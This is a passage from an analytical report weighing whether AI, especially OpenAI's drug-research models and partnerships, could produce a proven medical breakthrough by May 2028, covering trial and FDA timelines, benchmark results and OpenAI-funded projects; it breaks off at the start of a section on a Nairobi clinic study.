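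During trials, software can search medical records for eligible patients, choose hospitals that recruit well, and draft the documents that regulators require. The *Applied Clinical Trials* article argues that the biggest gain may come from shortening the gaps between trials, which grow when companies decide late or don't have the next team ready. Its author, Brian O'Dwyer, is an executive at IQVIA, which sells trial services to drug companies, and he gives no measurement of time saved. The lengthening in 2025 doesn't refute him, though, because companies did most of the work on those medicines before they had today's AI.

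Software can't shorten follow-up in the same way. If investigators want to know whether patients are still alive after a year, they have to wait a year. A trial that counts heart attacks can't end until enough patients have had one. The sponsor can enrol more people so that events accumulate sooner, but then enrolment takes longer or costs more. A quicker measure, such as tumour size, helps only if it reliably predicts how patients will fare, and sometimes it doesn't.

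Staff at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, also expect many of the remaining advances against disease to need both better models and more observations (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). The foundation is sensibly spending over $125 million on datasets, but most of them will help medicines that start trials after 2028.

### How AI-discovered medicines have done in trials

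AI could also help by reducing the number of medicines that fail. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) at the Boston Consulting Group published the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Most were still in trials in 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the study's success rates. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded, or about 87%, and in Phase 2, four of 10 succeeded.

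The Phase 1 result is too good to be chance alone. With 24 compounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, well above the 52% in the table. The Phase 2 interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which is compatible with AI having halved the usual success rate or doubled it. Jayatunga and colleagues described the 40% Phase 2 success rate as close to the historical average. It is higher than BIO's 29%, but ten compounds are too few to show which comparison is right.

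*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a natural explanation for the difference between the phases. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates well, which is most of what Phase 1 tests. It has shown no clear advantage in picking the right target, which matters most in Phase 2. For example, *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's setbacks, reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy when tested in patients.

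But the sample was also not random. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on kinds of chemistry that rarely cause safety problems. Such compounds would do well in Phase 1 whoever designed them. Jayatunga and colleagues also included existing medicines that AI had matched to new diseases, which have an advantage in Phase 1 because their safety is already established.

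A newer comparison deals with part of this problem. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes how small companies' AI-enabled programmes performed against other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. IQVIA's researchers checked that AI was involved instead of relying on companies' own claims. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than the others. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse.

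The Phase 1 advantage is more believable now that a better-matched sample shows the same pattern. But Roland says only that the group is relatively small. Most of the programmes also used AI to design a molecule against a target that was already known. Matching companies by size doesn't correct for that, so Bender's objection still applies. Success rates across the whole industry did not change.

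The effect on approvals is smaller than the Phase 1 figures suggest. If AI raises the Phase 1 success rate to 75% and every other rate in the table stays the same, a drug's chance of getting from its first human trial to approval rises from about 8% to 11%. With a Phase 1 rate of 87%, it would be 13%. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that the Boston Consulting Group also judged the net effect positive but modest. Most of the effect would come in the 2030s, when the additional drugs that passed Phase 1 come up for approval.

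### The FDA's review clock

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States submits an application, and the FDA takes 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. The agency then aims to decide on approval within ten months under a standard review, or within six under a priority review, which is for medicines that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The total wait is therefore about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority review. For a new use of a medicine already on sale, the ten or six months start on the day the application arrives.

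These goals come from an agreement between the FDA and the industry, under which companies pay fees that help fund reviews. Counting backward from 4 May 2028 gives the latest dates a company could apply.

| Application | Total review time | Latest submission |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine, standard review | 60 days plus 10 months | 4 May 2027 |
| New medicine, priority review | 60 days plus 6 months | 4 September 2027 |
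| New use of an approved medicine, standard review | 10 months | 4 July 2027 |
| New use of an approved medicine, priority review | 6 months | 4 November 2027 |

The current agreement runs until 30 September 2027, so it covers the first three dates. The fourth falls under whatever replaces it. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years since 1992, and a large change to the review times is unlikely.

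The dates are approximate limits. The FDA promises to meet its goals for 90% of applications, and it often approves cancer drugs early. It can also add three months if the company submits important new data. If it turns the application down, reviewing a substantial resubmission takes another six months, so a refusal after early autumn 2027 would almost certainly push approval past the deadline. Applying in Europe instead would not avoid the problem, because the European Medicines Agency's standard assessment takes 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, and the European Commission then has to issue the decision.

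### Faster routes

Accelerated approval, the route that imatinib took, shortens the trials but not the FDA's review. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can require that the trial meant to confirm the benefit be under way before it approves the medicine. Many accelerated approvals for cancer rest on trials without a comparison group, which would not satisfy the middle reading.

The national priority voucher shortens the FDA's review. The agency announced it in June 2025 for products that served national priorities, such as meeting a large unmet medical need or manufacturing in America, and aimed to decide on them in one to two months. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than normal. A company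 with a working voucher could apply as late as March 2028 and still get a decision by May.

Nobody should count on the FDA voucher programme's fast reviews now. According to McGovern, Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA has shelved the programme and that new applications are not advancing. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is ongoing. But the agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, and its career scientists have taken back control of the timetables for the nine drugs still in the programme. RAPS's conference report *DIA* quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, who had called the one-to-two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". A new commissioner could revive the vouchers, but there may not be one soon. Lupkin (2026) reported on 18 November, in *White House withdraws nominee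 for FDA commissioner*, that the administration had dropped its candidate, Heidi Overton, shortly before an expected Senate committee vote.

Emergency use authorisation is faster still, but much narrower. The health secretary must first declare an emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat, so cancer and Alzheimer's disease do not qualify. The FDA may then authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available.

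Some treatments fit only one patient, because they correct a mutation that hardly anyone else has. No company could run a Phase 3 trial of such a treatment. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for these cases, and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. A developer would show that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease, that it reached its target in the body, and that the patient then did better than the disease's usual course would predict. After success in several patients in a row, the FDA could approve the method, even though each patient gets a slightly different version. Such an approval would lack the randomly assigned comparison group that the middle reading requires.

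Expanded access, often called compassionate use, is permission to take an unapproved medicine outside a trial. The patient must have a serious disease and no comparable alternative, and the company must agree to supply the medicine. The FDA allows nearly all of these requests, often within days. Expanded access is the quickest way for a new medicine to reach a sick person, but the medicine stays at stage four.

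### A compound found on the day of the remark

Suppose an AI model designs a compound for Parkinson's disease on 4 November 2026, and the compound is good enough to become a drug candidate the same day. This assumption skips four or five years of laboratory work. Researchers publish results from tests in cells early in 2027, and the forecast comes true on the lenient reading.

The developer then needs about a year for manufacturing and animal safety studies, until around November 2027. The FDA has 30 days to object to a human trial, so the first volunteer takes a dose in December. When the forecast period ends in May 2028, the trial is five months old. The doctors are still raising the dose, the volunteers may all be healthy, and nobody knows whether the compound helps people with Parkinson's.

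If each stage took the average time in the table, the compound would leave Phase 1 in early 2030, Phase 2 in late 2033 and Phase 3 in early 2037. Approval would come in mid-2038, ten years after Brockman's deadline, and the compound's chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval would be about 8%. If AI and a very determined company halved the usual length of the trials, approval would still come in about 2033.

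### A medicine already in Phase 3

Suppose a heart failure medicine was already in Phase 3 when Brockman spoke, and its trial enrolled the last patient that day. The trial follows each patient for six months, so the final visit is on 4 May 2027. The statisticians then need about two months to check and analyse the data. If the medicine works and the company publishes the results in July, the forecast comes true on the middle reading ten months before the deadline, provided that AI contributed enough.

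Approval takes longer. Four months is a good pace for writing the application, which would then reach the FDA in early November 2027. Even with priority review, the FDA would decide in July 2028, two months after the window closes. If the trial had finished three months sooner, the decision would have come in April, just before the window closed.

If analysis again takes two months and the application four, a medicine with priority review needs its final patient visit by about 4 March 2027. With a standard review, the deadline for that visit was 4 November 2026, the day of the remark. If the company only has to publish a result, the last visit can be as late as about March 2028. If the trial follows patients for a year and takes the average time to enrol them, it must have opened in autumn 2025. So nearly all the trials of new medicines that could make the middle reading come true were already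 running when Brockman made his forecast, and they can be found in public registries. By BIO's rates, a medicine in Phase 3 has a 53% chance of eventual approval, whether or not that comes by May 2028.

Repurposed medicines leave more time for testing, because a trial in a new disease could open in early 2027. The trial would still have to recruit patients faster than average and measure an outcome that occurs within weeks, such as survival from a severe infection. That rules out most research on diseases that progress slowly.

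### Has anyone done it in 18 months?

A medical advance can take less than 18 months, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. Scientists in China released the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. In November, Pfizer and BioNTech reported a randomised trial of about 43,500 people in which 162 in the placebo group caught Covid-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. The FDA authorised their vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence was released. The vaccine therefore met the middle reading's standard of proven benefit seven months before an 18-month deadline.

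Full FDA approval came on 23 August 2021, after 19 months, and would have missed an 18-month deadline like Brockman's. The European Union had already granted a conditional authorisation, which permits sale, in December 2020.

Before Covid, researchers had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades, and they had learned from studies of the related viruses behind SARS and MERS which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Governments agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build factories and run trial phases side by side without risking bankruptcy. The virus was also spreading so widely that Pfizer's large trial, which started in late July, had enough infections to give an answer in under four months. The same trial might have taken years if the infection had been rare.

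Pfizer's Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, is a closer match for the compound found on the day of the remark. The company's chemists first made its active ingredient in July 2020, and the FDA authorised the pill for emergency use 17 months later, in December 2021. They had started from a compound designed against SARS nearly two decades earlier. Researchers had to follow each patient for only 28 days to see whether they were hospitalised or died. A new pandemic before May 2028 could create similar conditions, and an AI-designed drug or vaccine might then go from design to proven benefit within the window. Outside a pandemic, hardly any disease combines so many patients, such fast outcomes and so much money.

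KJ Muldoon received his first dose of a custom gene-editing treatment in February 2025, about six months after his diagnosis. He was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disease in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. The ammonia damages the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru had a gene editor made to correct the single wrong letter in his DNA, packed it in tiny fat particles that travel to the liver, and tested it in mice and monkeys. The FDA authorised its use for KJ alone within a week of the request. After treatment began, he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control the ammonia, and he went home in June 2025.

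His doctors knew exactly which letter to change, and the liver is the easiest organ to reach with such particles. The team had spent years on similar editors for other liver diseases, and suppliers did much of their work free or at a discount. He was also in enough danger to justify a risk that doctors would not take with a healthier child. His improvement is convincing because babies with this disease do not get better on their own, but he still needed some medicine afterwards, and his doctors did not call him cured. The method may soon help others with faults in a single gene that acts in the liver. Type 2 diabetes and most other common diseases have no single letter to correct, because they involve many genes as well as the way people live.

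## OpenAI's research on new medicines

Brockman named no project in his reported remarks, so it is unclear which of OpenAI's efforts he had in mind. In November 2026 the company was selling a model for drug research, had just bought a start-up that helps run drug programmes, and was about to publish two papers on designing medicines. It had also worked with a longevity company on making old cells behave like young ones. The foundation that controls OpenAI was paying for research on Alzheimer's disease and for medical datasets. OpenAI's work on diagnosis and existing treatments could reach patients sooner, but it involves no new medicines.

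### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, on 16 April 2026. Scientists can use it to search the literature, look up genes and proteins in public databases, analyse results and plan experiments. The first customers OpenAI listed included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI gives access only to organisations that pass a safety review, because the model's capabilities could also help someone make a biological weapon.

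According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI stressed to reporters that it had designed the model to gather evidence, suggest hypotheses and support analysis, and that the model would not replace expert judgement or real-world testing. The model is therefore meant to help during the years of laboratory work before any trial begins.

For one test at the launch, Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI, supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. In one task the model used an RNA's sequence to predict how well it would work, and in the other it wrote new sequences. OpenAI compared the results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and at about the 84th on writing sequences.

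Scoring the best of ten attempts makes the model look better than its typical attempt would. The best of ten randomly chosen experts will rank, on average, at about the 91st percentile. So a model that was no better than a typical expert, and whose attempts varied as much as the experts' scores, would do about as well as OpenAI's model on prediction and usually better on writing sequences. The attempts by OpenAI's model probably resembled one another more than ten different people's would, in which case its typical attempt was better than this comparison suggests, but OpenAI doesn't report the typical attempt. The best of ten is a fair measure for a laboratory that can test all ten ideas, but a laboratory that can test only one has to pick it in advance, so it needs to know how good a typical attempt is.

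OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind in June, and the gains were small. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares it with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model at the time. On a test of long genetics analyses, GPT-Rosalind was right 21.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 20.4%. Its lead was larger, 63.2% to 55.8%, on working out how a change to a laboratory procedure would affect the result. The same month, OpenAI conceded in *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) that real research rarely looks like "a clean prediction problem", and introduced a broader test with tasks written by experts. In November, OpenAI's best published results in chemistry and protein design came from general GPT-6 models. When Brockman talked of applying OpenAI's models to the life sciences, he may well have meant these general models rather than GPT-Rosalind.

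GPT-Rosalind left preview on 11 September and became available to eligible organisations worldwide. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk was already a customer. In the June announcement, one of its vice-presidents welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery, which suggests that the company's work with it was just starting. Neither the April nor the June announcement reports a result from a customer's own research. However, drug companies often keep early projects secret, so a customer could have a promising compound that it hasn't disclosed.

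In published tests, GPT-Rosalind has reached stage one, the computer benchmark. Customers could take it to stage two well before May 2028, since that requires only one paper on a compound that works in diseased cells. Getting a new compound into a person by then is much harder. If a customer started on the day of the April launch and took 18 months to get a candidate, as Insilico did with its lung drug, it would have one in October 2027. Manufacturing and animal safety studies would take another year, so the first volunteer would take a dose in October 2028, five months after the forecast period ends.

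### What MedChemBench measures

In medicinal chemistry, researchers repeatedly change and test molecules to develop a drug candidate. This is difficult because a change that improves one property often worsens another. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published on 20 November 2026, introduced MedChemBench, a benchmark of this work.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains how MedChemBench works. OpenAI took 117 recent papers and patents and cut off the record of each project partway through. The model is given the target, the researchers' goal, the compounds they had tried and some of the results. OpenAI withholds what the researchers found next and uses it to mark the answers. Of the 99 tasks, 48 involve choosing which molecule the team should take forward, and 26 involve predicting how changing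 part of a molecule would change its properties. The rest cover absorption, safety, design, how to make a compound, and what a laboratory test measures.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5% of the available credit. The model before it, GPT-6 Astra, earned 83.3%.

| Skill | Share of the total credit | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the molecule correctly | 37% | 95% |
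| Explaining the evidence | 36% | 91% |
| Ranking and choosing compounds | 18% | 50% |
| Predicting measurements | 9% | 47% |

Nearly three-quarters of the credit is for drawing molecules and explaining evidence, so a model can score above 80% while earning only half the credit for choosing compounds. OpenAI's models have become much better at drawing. One task required a model to attach two pieces to a core and keep a ring of 18 atoms intact. GPT-6 Astra did this correctly in all ten attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring of 15 atoms instead. The improvement matters because a chemist who works from the wrong ring is studying a different molecule.

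There has been much less progress in choosing compounds. Across the 11 models in the paper, scores ranged from 44% to 53% for ranking and choosing, and from 38% to 47% for predicting measurements. GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessors at interpreting the chemistry, but not much better at deciding what to do. One task concerned compounds that block PRMT5, a protein targeted in cancer research. Experimental results hidden from the model showed that one compound blocked the protein at a lower concentration, but another entered cells more easily and broke down more slowly. Medicinal chemists make such choices every week, and a wrong one can delay their work by months.

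The low scores may understate the models' ability a little. OpenAI often marked a predicted number against a single past measurement, and repeating the study might have given a different result. A good design can also lose marks for differing from the published one. But the models may have read some of the papers during training, which would make their scores too high. They answered in one attempt, without tools or new experiments, whereas a chemist would calculate, test and try again. *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's caution that the results "do not establish whether models can discover new drugs".

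Scores reported between now and 2028 will be comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark. In June OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind had scored 27.5% on a test also called MedChemBench. By November even the weakest of its models scored 35%. The company has probably changed the tasks or the marking, so the two results don't show that its models became three times as capable in five months. OpenAI also says that the present version is close to its ceiling and needs harder tasks. No score on any version would satisfy even the lenient reading, because the benchmark stays at stage one however well a model does. More useful evidence would come from a laboratory that made the compounds chosen by the model and those chosen by chemists, then counted how many rounds each needed to reach a drug candidate.

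An older model with access to a laboratory has already found something new. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4, working with a system from the company Molecule.one, looked for ways to improve Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that chemists use to join parts of a drug molecule. It found an unexpected additive that raised the yield for more than 80% of the starting materials tested. The result held up in laboratory experiments, and a better reaction lets chemists make compounds faster. But the work was about how to make molecules and didn't require them to have any effect on a disease, so it doesn't reach stage two.

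### Proteins designed by GPT-6

Four days after MedChemBench, OpenAI published an experiment closer to an actual medicine. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that OpenAI's general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary computer code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what it can stick to. Many modern medicines, including all antibodies, are proteins that stick to a target and block it. Researchers used to find these proteins by immunising animals or screening billions of variants, but now they try to design them from scratch on a computer.

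In the main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structure of a target and asked it to design a small protein that would bind to the target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the preprint, describes the steps for one target, IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. Users could also ask in plain words for a set number of spirals in the protein, or for a particular amino acid to be buried where the proteins meet.

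Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and specialised tools screened the designs to select which ones to make. Onava, a protein company working with OpenAI, produced 322 of them and tested whether they bound to their intended targets. Thirty-five (10.9%) did. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the count for each of the five targets.

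| Target | What it does in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Drives inflammation, for example in psoriasis | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow, including in tumours | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Helps tumours to hold off the immune system | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Helps immune cells to survive and multiply | 3 |
| TrkA | Takes part in signalling pain | 1 |

Getting at least one success on every target is impressive for a model not built for biology. But just over half of the successes were on IL-17A, so the overall rate depends heavily on which targets OpenAI chose. It also depends on the specialised tools. The 322 designs had already passed screening, and the test can't separate the contribution of GPT-6.2's shapes from that of the sequences and the screening. 凤凰网 concludes that OpenAI's claim to need no specialised biology model holds only for the first half of the process.

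The natural comparison is with RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing proteins. Its developers reported in 2023 that 19% of its designs bound, across five targets that also included IL-7Rα. OpenAI's rate is a little over half of that, and specialised tools have improved since 2023. OpenAI acknowledges the gap but points out that a success rate depends on how strictly the designers screen beforehand and on what they count as binding. The two percentages therefore don't show which model designs better. A fair comparison would put shapes from both models through the same screening and laboratory tests.

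OpenAI did better on MotifBench, a computer test in which a model builds a protein around a fixed piece of structure. An unreleased internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, against 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. oaoage, citing the preprint, warns that the models may have remembered the answers to some of the benchmarks. All of this is stage-one evidence, but the internal model's strong result suggests that OpenAI's next laboratory results will be better than 10.9%.

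The antibody experiments had much higher success rates because they were easier. In each one, the model started from proteins that already worked. An antibody binds to its target with a few loops at its tip. GPT-6.2 rewrote three loops on each of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies of a kind found in camels and llamas. Of 182 new versions, 128 still bound to the target, or 70%. In a similar test on fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 new versions still bound, or 66%. This skill is valuable because companies often need to change an antibody that binds well but clumps together or is hard to manufacture. However, it is closer to editing, so the difference between 70% and 10.9% does not show that the model improved.

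All these experiments measured binding, which is only the first thing a medicine has to do. A protein can bind to IL-17A at a spot where it doesn't stop IL-17A from causing inflammation. It may also detach too soon or bind to other proteins. The kidneys often clear small proteins within hours, and the immune system may attack an unfamiliar one. Even a protein that passed every later test would have to compete with the antibodies doctors already use against IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1. But the success of those antibodies shows that blocking these targets helps patients, so a new protein that blocked one of them would be less likely than most drug candidates to fail in Phase 2.

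The result barely reaches stage two. The proteins acted on isolated targets as their designers intended, but nobody has reported that they changed how a diseased cell behaves. The preprint appeared 20 days into the window, so the judges might already have to decide whether it meets the lenient reading of the forecast. They could reasonably say no, because that reading requires a result that bears on a named disease, and binding to a target that plays a part in several diseases is a weak connection. A follow-up experiment would probably settle the question. The lenient reading would be met if one of the 18 proteins that bind IL-17A reduced inflammation in skin cells from people with psoriasis, which a laboratory could test in a few months.

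These proteins are unlikely to get far beyond that by May 2028. If one had been ready for safety studies on the day of publication, it could have reached its first volunteer around the end of 2027. Probably none was ready, because a first design usually needs many rounds of improvement. They could realistically produce a result in animals within the forecast window, but not proof of benefit in patients.

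### Orchestra Bio and the drug companies

OpenAI announced on 20 October 2026, two weeks before Brockman spoke, that it had bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose software helps drug companies manage their programmes. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that scientists can give the software's AI agents jobs such as monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting likely delays. The price is not public. OpenAI is combining the software with Rosalind, and wants to help scientists make discoveries and manage the work of turning them into treatments.

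This purchase fits the word "delivery" better than anything else the company has done in drug research. Such software could plausibly shorten the gaps between trials and the time spent on paperwork. The heart failure medicine in the earlier example would miss the window by two months, and its developer spent four months writing the FDA application. If software cut that to two months, the FDA's decision would arrive in early May 2028, just about in time.

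But neither announcement includes a measurement of the time saved, and Orchestra's product does not fit on the scale of evidence because it neither treats nor diagnoses anyone. If AI wrote the paperwork for a medicine that human chemists had discovered ten years earlier, patients would benefit from getting it sooner, but few people would say that AI had found a treatment. A faster application would not count under the middle reading either, because AI must have contributed to the benefit that a trial proved.

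The same question arises with OpenAI's partners, some of which have medicines in late trials. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* reports that the partnership with Novo Nordisk will begin with research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and that OpenAI had earlier agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio. Any of these companies might get a medicine approved by May 2028, and OpenAI could then truthfully say that the company uses its models. But a new medicine approved by then must have been in human trials for years before GPT-Rosalind existed, so the models can't have discovered it. The company might have used them to choose patients for a trial, or to identify from the data which patients respond best. Such a contribution could be large enough to count if the company documents it.

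OpenAI has also considered taking a direct stake in new drugs. Altman said in February 2026 that the company might pay for a drug developer's use of its models and "get some royalty" from what the developer discovers, but that it had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). A royalty agreement would help anyone judge the forecast, because it would have to specify which medicine the AI had helped to find. But an agreement signed after February 2026 for a new compound would face the same timetable as GPT-Rosalind, and would be very unlikely to produce a proven medicine by the deadline.

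### Retro Biosciences and the ageing of cells

OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences, a Californian company that aims to lengthen healthy human life, is its closest project to Brockman's phrase about death becoming a choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* notes that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested $180 million in Retro, which gives him a personal interest in the results.

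The work builds on the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka's 2006 discovery that four proteins, now called the Yamanaka factors, can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can grow into any tissue. The natural proteins convert only a tiny share of treated cells. OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, to suggest better versions, and Retro's scientists tested two redesigned factors on cells in the laboratory.

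In *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*, oskarpearson reports that cells given the redesigned proteins produced over 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells given the natural ones, and were better at repairing damage to their DNA. These markers show that a cell is turning into a stem cell. The increase doesn't mean that the cells were 50 times younger, or that 50 times as many of them completed the change. For a therapy against ageing, doctors would want to make cells younger without turning them all the way back into stem cells, because a cell in the eye or the heart that goes that far stops doing its job and may start a tumour. Stronger proteins may help with that or may make it more dangerous, and only further experiments can show which.

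The Decoder warned in its early report that outside scientists could not check the result until the companies published it. OpenAI described the work publicly in 2025, before the forecast window, so this stage-two result can't count towards the forecast unless something new comes of it.

Other scientists have already begun testing cell reprogramming in people. In June, Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* that doctors had treated the first participant in a trial of a therapy from Life Biosciences, a Boston company. Medical Daily's *FDA Clears First Human Epigenetic Reprogramming Trial in U.S* (2026) describes the trial as the first of its kind to get FDA clearance. The therapy delivers three of Yamanaka's natural factors to the eye to treat optic nerve damage. In October, Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that an experimental therapy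 may have rejuvenated ageing eye cells in humans. This is exciting, but it is stage-four evidence, and the rejuvenation is not yet certain. OpenAI and Retro had no part in the trial.

In 2025, Retro was preparing to test a pill for Alzheimer's disease in people. The pill helps cells clear out their waste, but it does not contain the redesigned factors. A therapy that did contain them might reach a first patient by May 2028 if Retro moved very fast and had started its safety studies by the end of 2026. It would probably treat one ageing organ, most likely the eye, which is small and easy to reach. Researchers would have to follow healthy people for decades to learn whether such a treatment postpones death.

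### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation launched a programme called AI for Alzheimer's in April 2026. Mahajan and Trefethen say it targets one disease that affects many families, and they believe AI can help scientists develop better treatments for it. Alzheimer's is a worthy choice, but it takes years to disable a person. The main trial of lecanemab, an antibody that slows the disease slightly, treated each patient for 18 months, the full length of Brockman's window. To produce results within that window, a similar trial would have needed to enrol its last patient before he made the forecast. Treatments for symptoms such as agitation can show results within weeks, but a programme that began in April 2026 would still need a medicine ready to test.

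The foundation's second programme, Public Data for Health, followed in September with the $125 million in grants for datasets. It is based on the view that many of the remaining breakthroughs will need new observations, which is in tension with the optimism of Brockman and Altman, who both reasoned from mathematics. Mahajan and Trefethen point out that mathematicians can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data. If they are right about medicine, a model that can solve old problems in mathematics may still be unable to make progress on a disease until someone has done the measurements. Both views can be true, since existing data may hold discoveries that nobody has noticed, but the people who award the foundation's grants evidently don't think those will be enough.

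One grant goes to OpenADMET, a project that will measure how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down small molecules, and run blind competitions to predict the results. The foundation hopes this will reduce drug failures in trials. It should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because problems with how the body handles a drug often show up in Phase 1, where AI-designed compounds already do well. A grant to CTD Commons may do more to reduce Phase 2 failures. That project will try to obtain and publish the confidential files of abandoned drugs, including animal results and letters from the FDA, so that other teams can learn why the drugs failed.

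The grant closest to reaching patients gave the University of North Carolina $40 million for research on personalised cancer vaccines. To make one, scientists sequence a patient's tumour and predict which protein fragments appear on its surface. The vaccine then trains the immune system to attack cells that carry those fragments. The predictions are often wrong because researchers seldom measure the surface directly. The university will measure it for hundreds of tumours and publish the data. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports that the researchers will also compare several vaccine formulations in clinical trials in people with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form that does not respond to many of the usual drugs.

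These trials could well have enrolled patients by May 2028, which would put the vaccines at stage four. As described, the trials could not satisfy the middle reading, because they will measure how strongly the immune system responds to the tumour. Regulators don't accept an immune response as proof of benefit, and cancer vaccines have a long history of producing strong responses in patients whose tumours kept growing.

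## OpenAI's work on diagnosis and existing treatments

OpenAI could deliver soonest by improving diagnosis and helping patients find existing treatments. The new proteins, rejuvenated cells and cancer vaccines that it and its foundation support are probably years from proven benefit, but a better diagnosis could help someone within days. If a model recognises a disease that several doctors have missed, and an approved medicine for it exists, nobody has to design a compound, test it in animals or wait for the FDA. Brockman made a similar point on *No Priors* when he said that patients miss treatments already described in papers. Researchers have already tested parts of this approach on real patients.

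### A health business in three parts

In a September 2026 podcast interview, which 张 transcribes in part, Brockman divided OpenAI's health business into three parts. The first serves consumers, 300 million of whom ask health questions each week. The second is a version tuned for clinicians. The third sells directly to hospitals and includes an integration with Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for medical records. He expects the three to strengthen one another as they mature.

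Brockman illustrated the need for AI in diagnosis with his wife's case. She saw one specialist after another for five years before she was diagnosed with a genetic disease that affects her whole body. He blames a system in which specialists know their own fields and information doesn't pass between them. He argues that an AI with deep knowledge of every field could find connections that human doctors miss. Her case shows why people want such a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool would have found her disease sooner.

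Brockman also said in the interview that ChatGPT's health answers were changing the lives of users and the people they love. They may be, but the 300 million figure is only the number of people who ask. If the answers led one in 10,000 of them to get a treatment they needed, 30,000 people would benefit each week, but just as many would be worse off if the answers led the same share to put off seeing a doctor they needed.

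### Two studies in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested an OpenAI model in ordinary care. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at key points in the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing, but can then ignore it.

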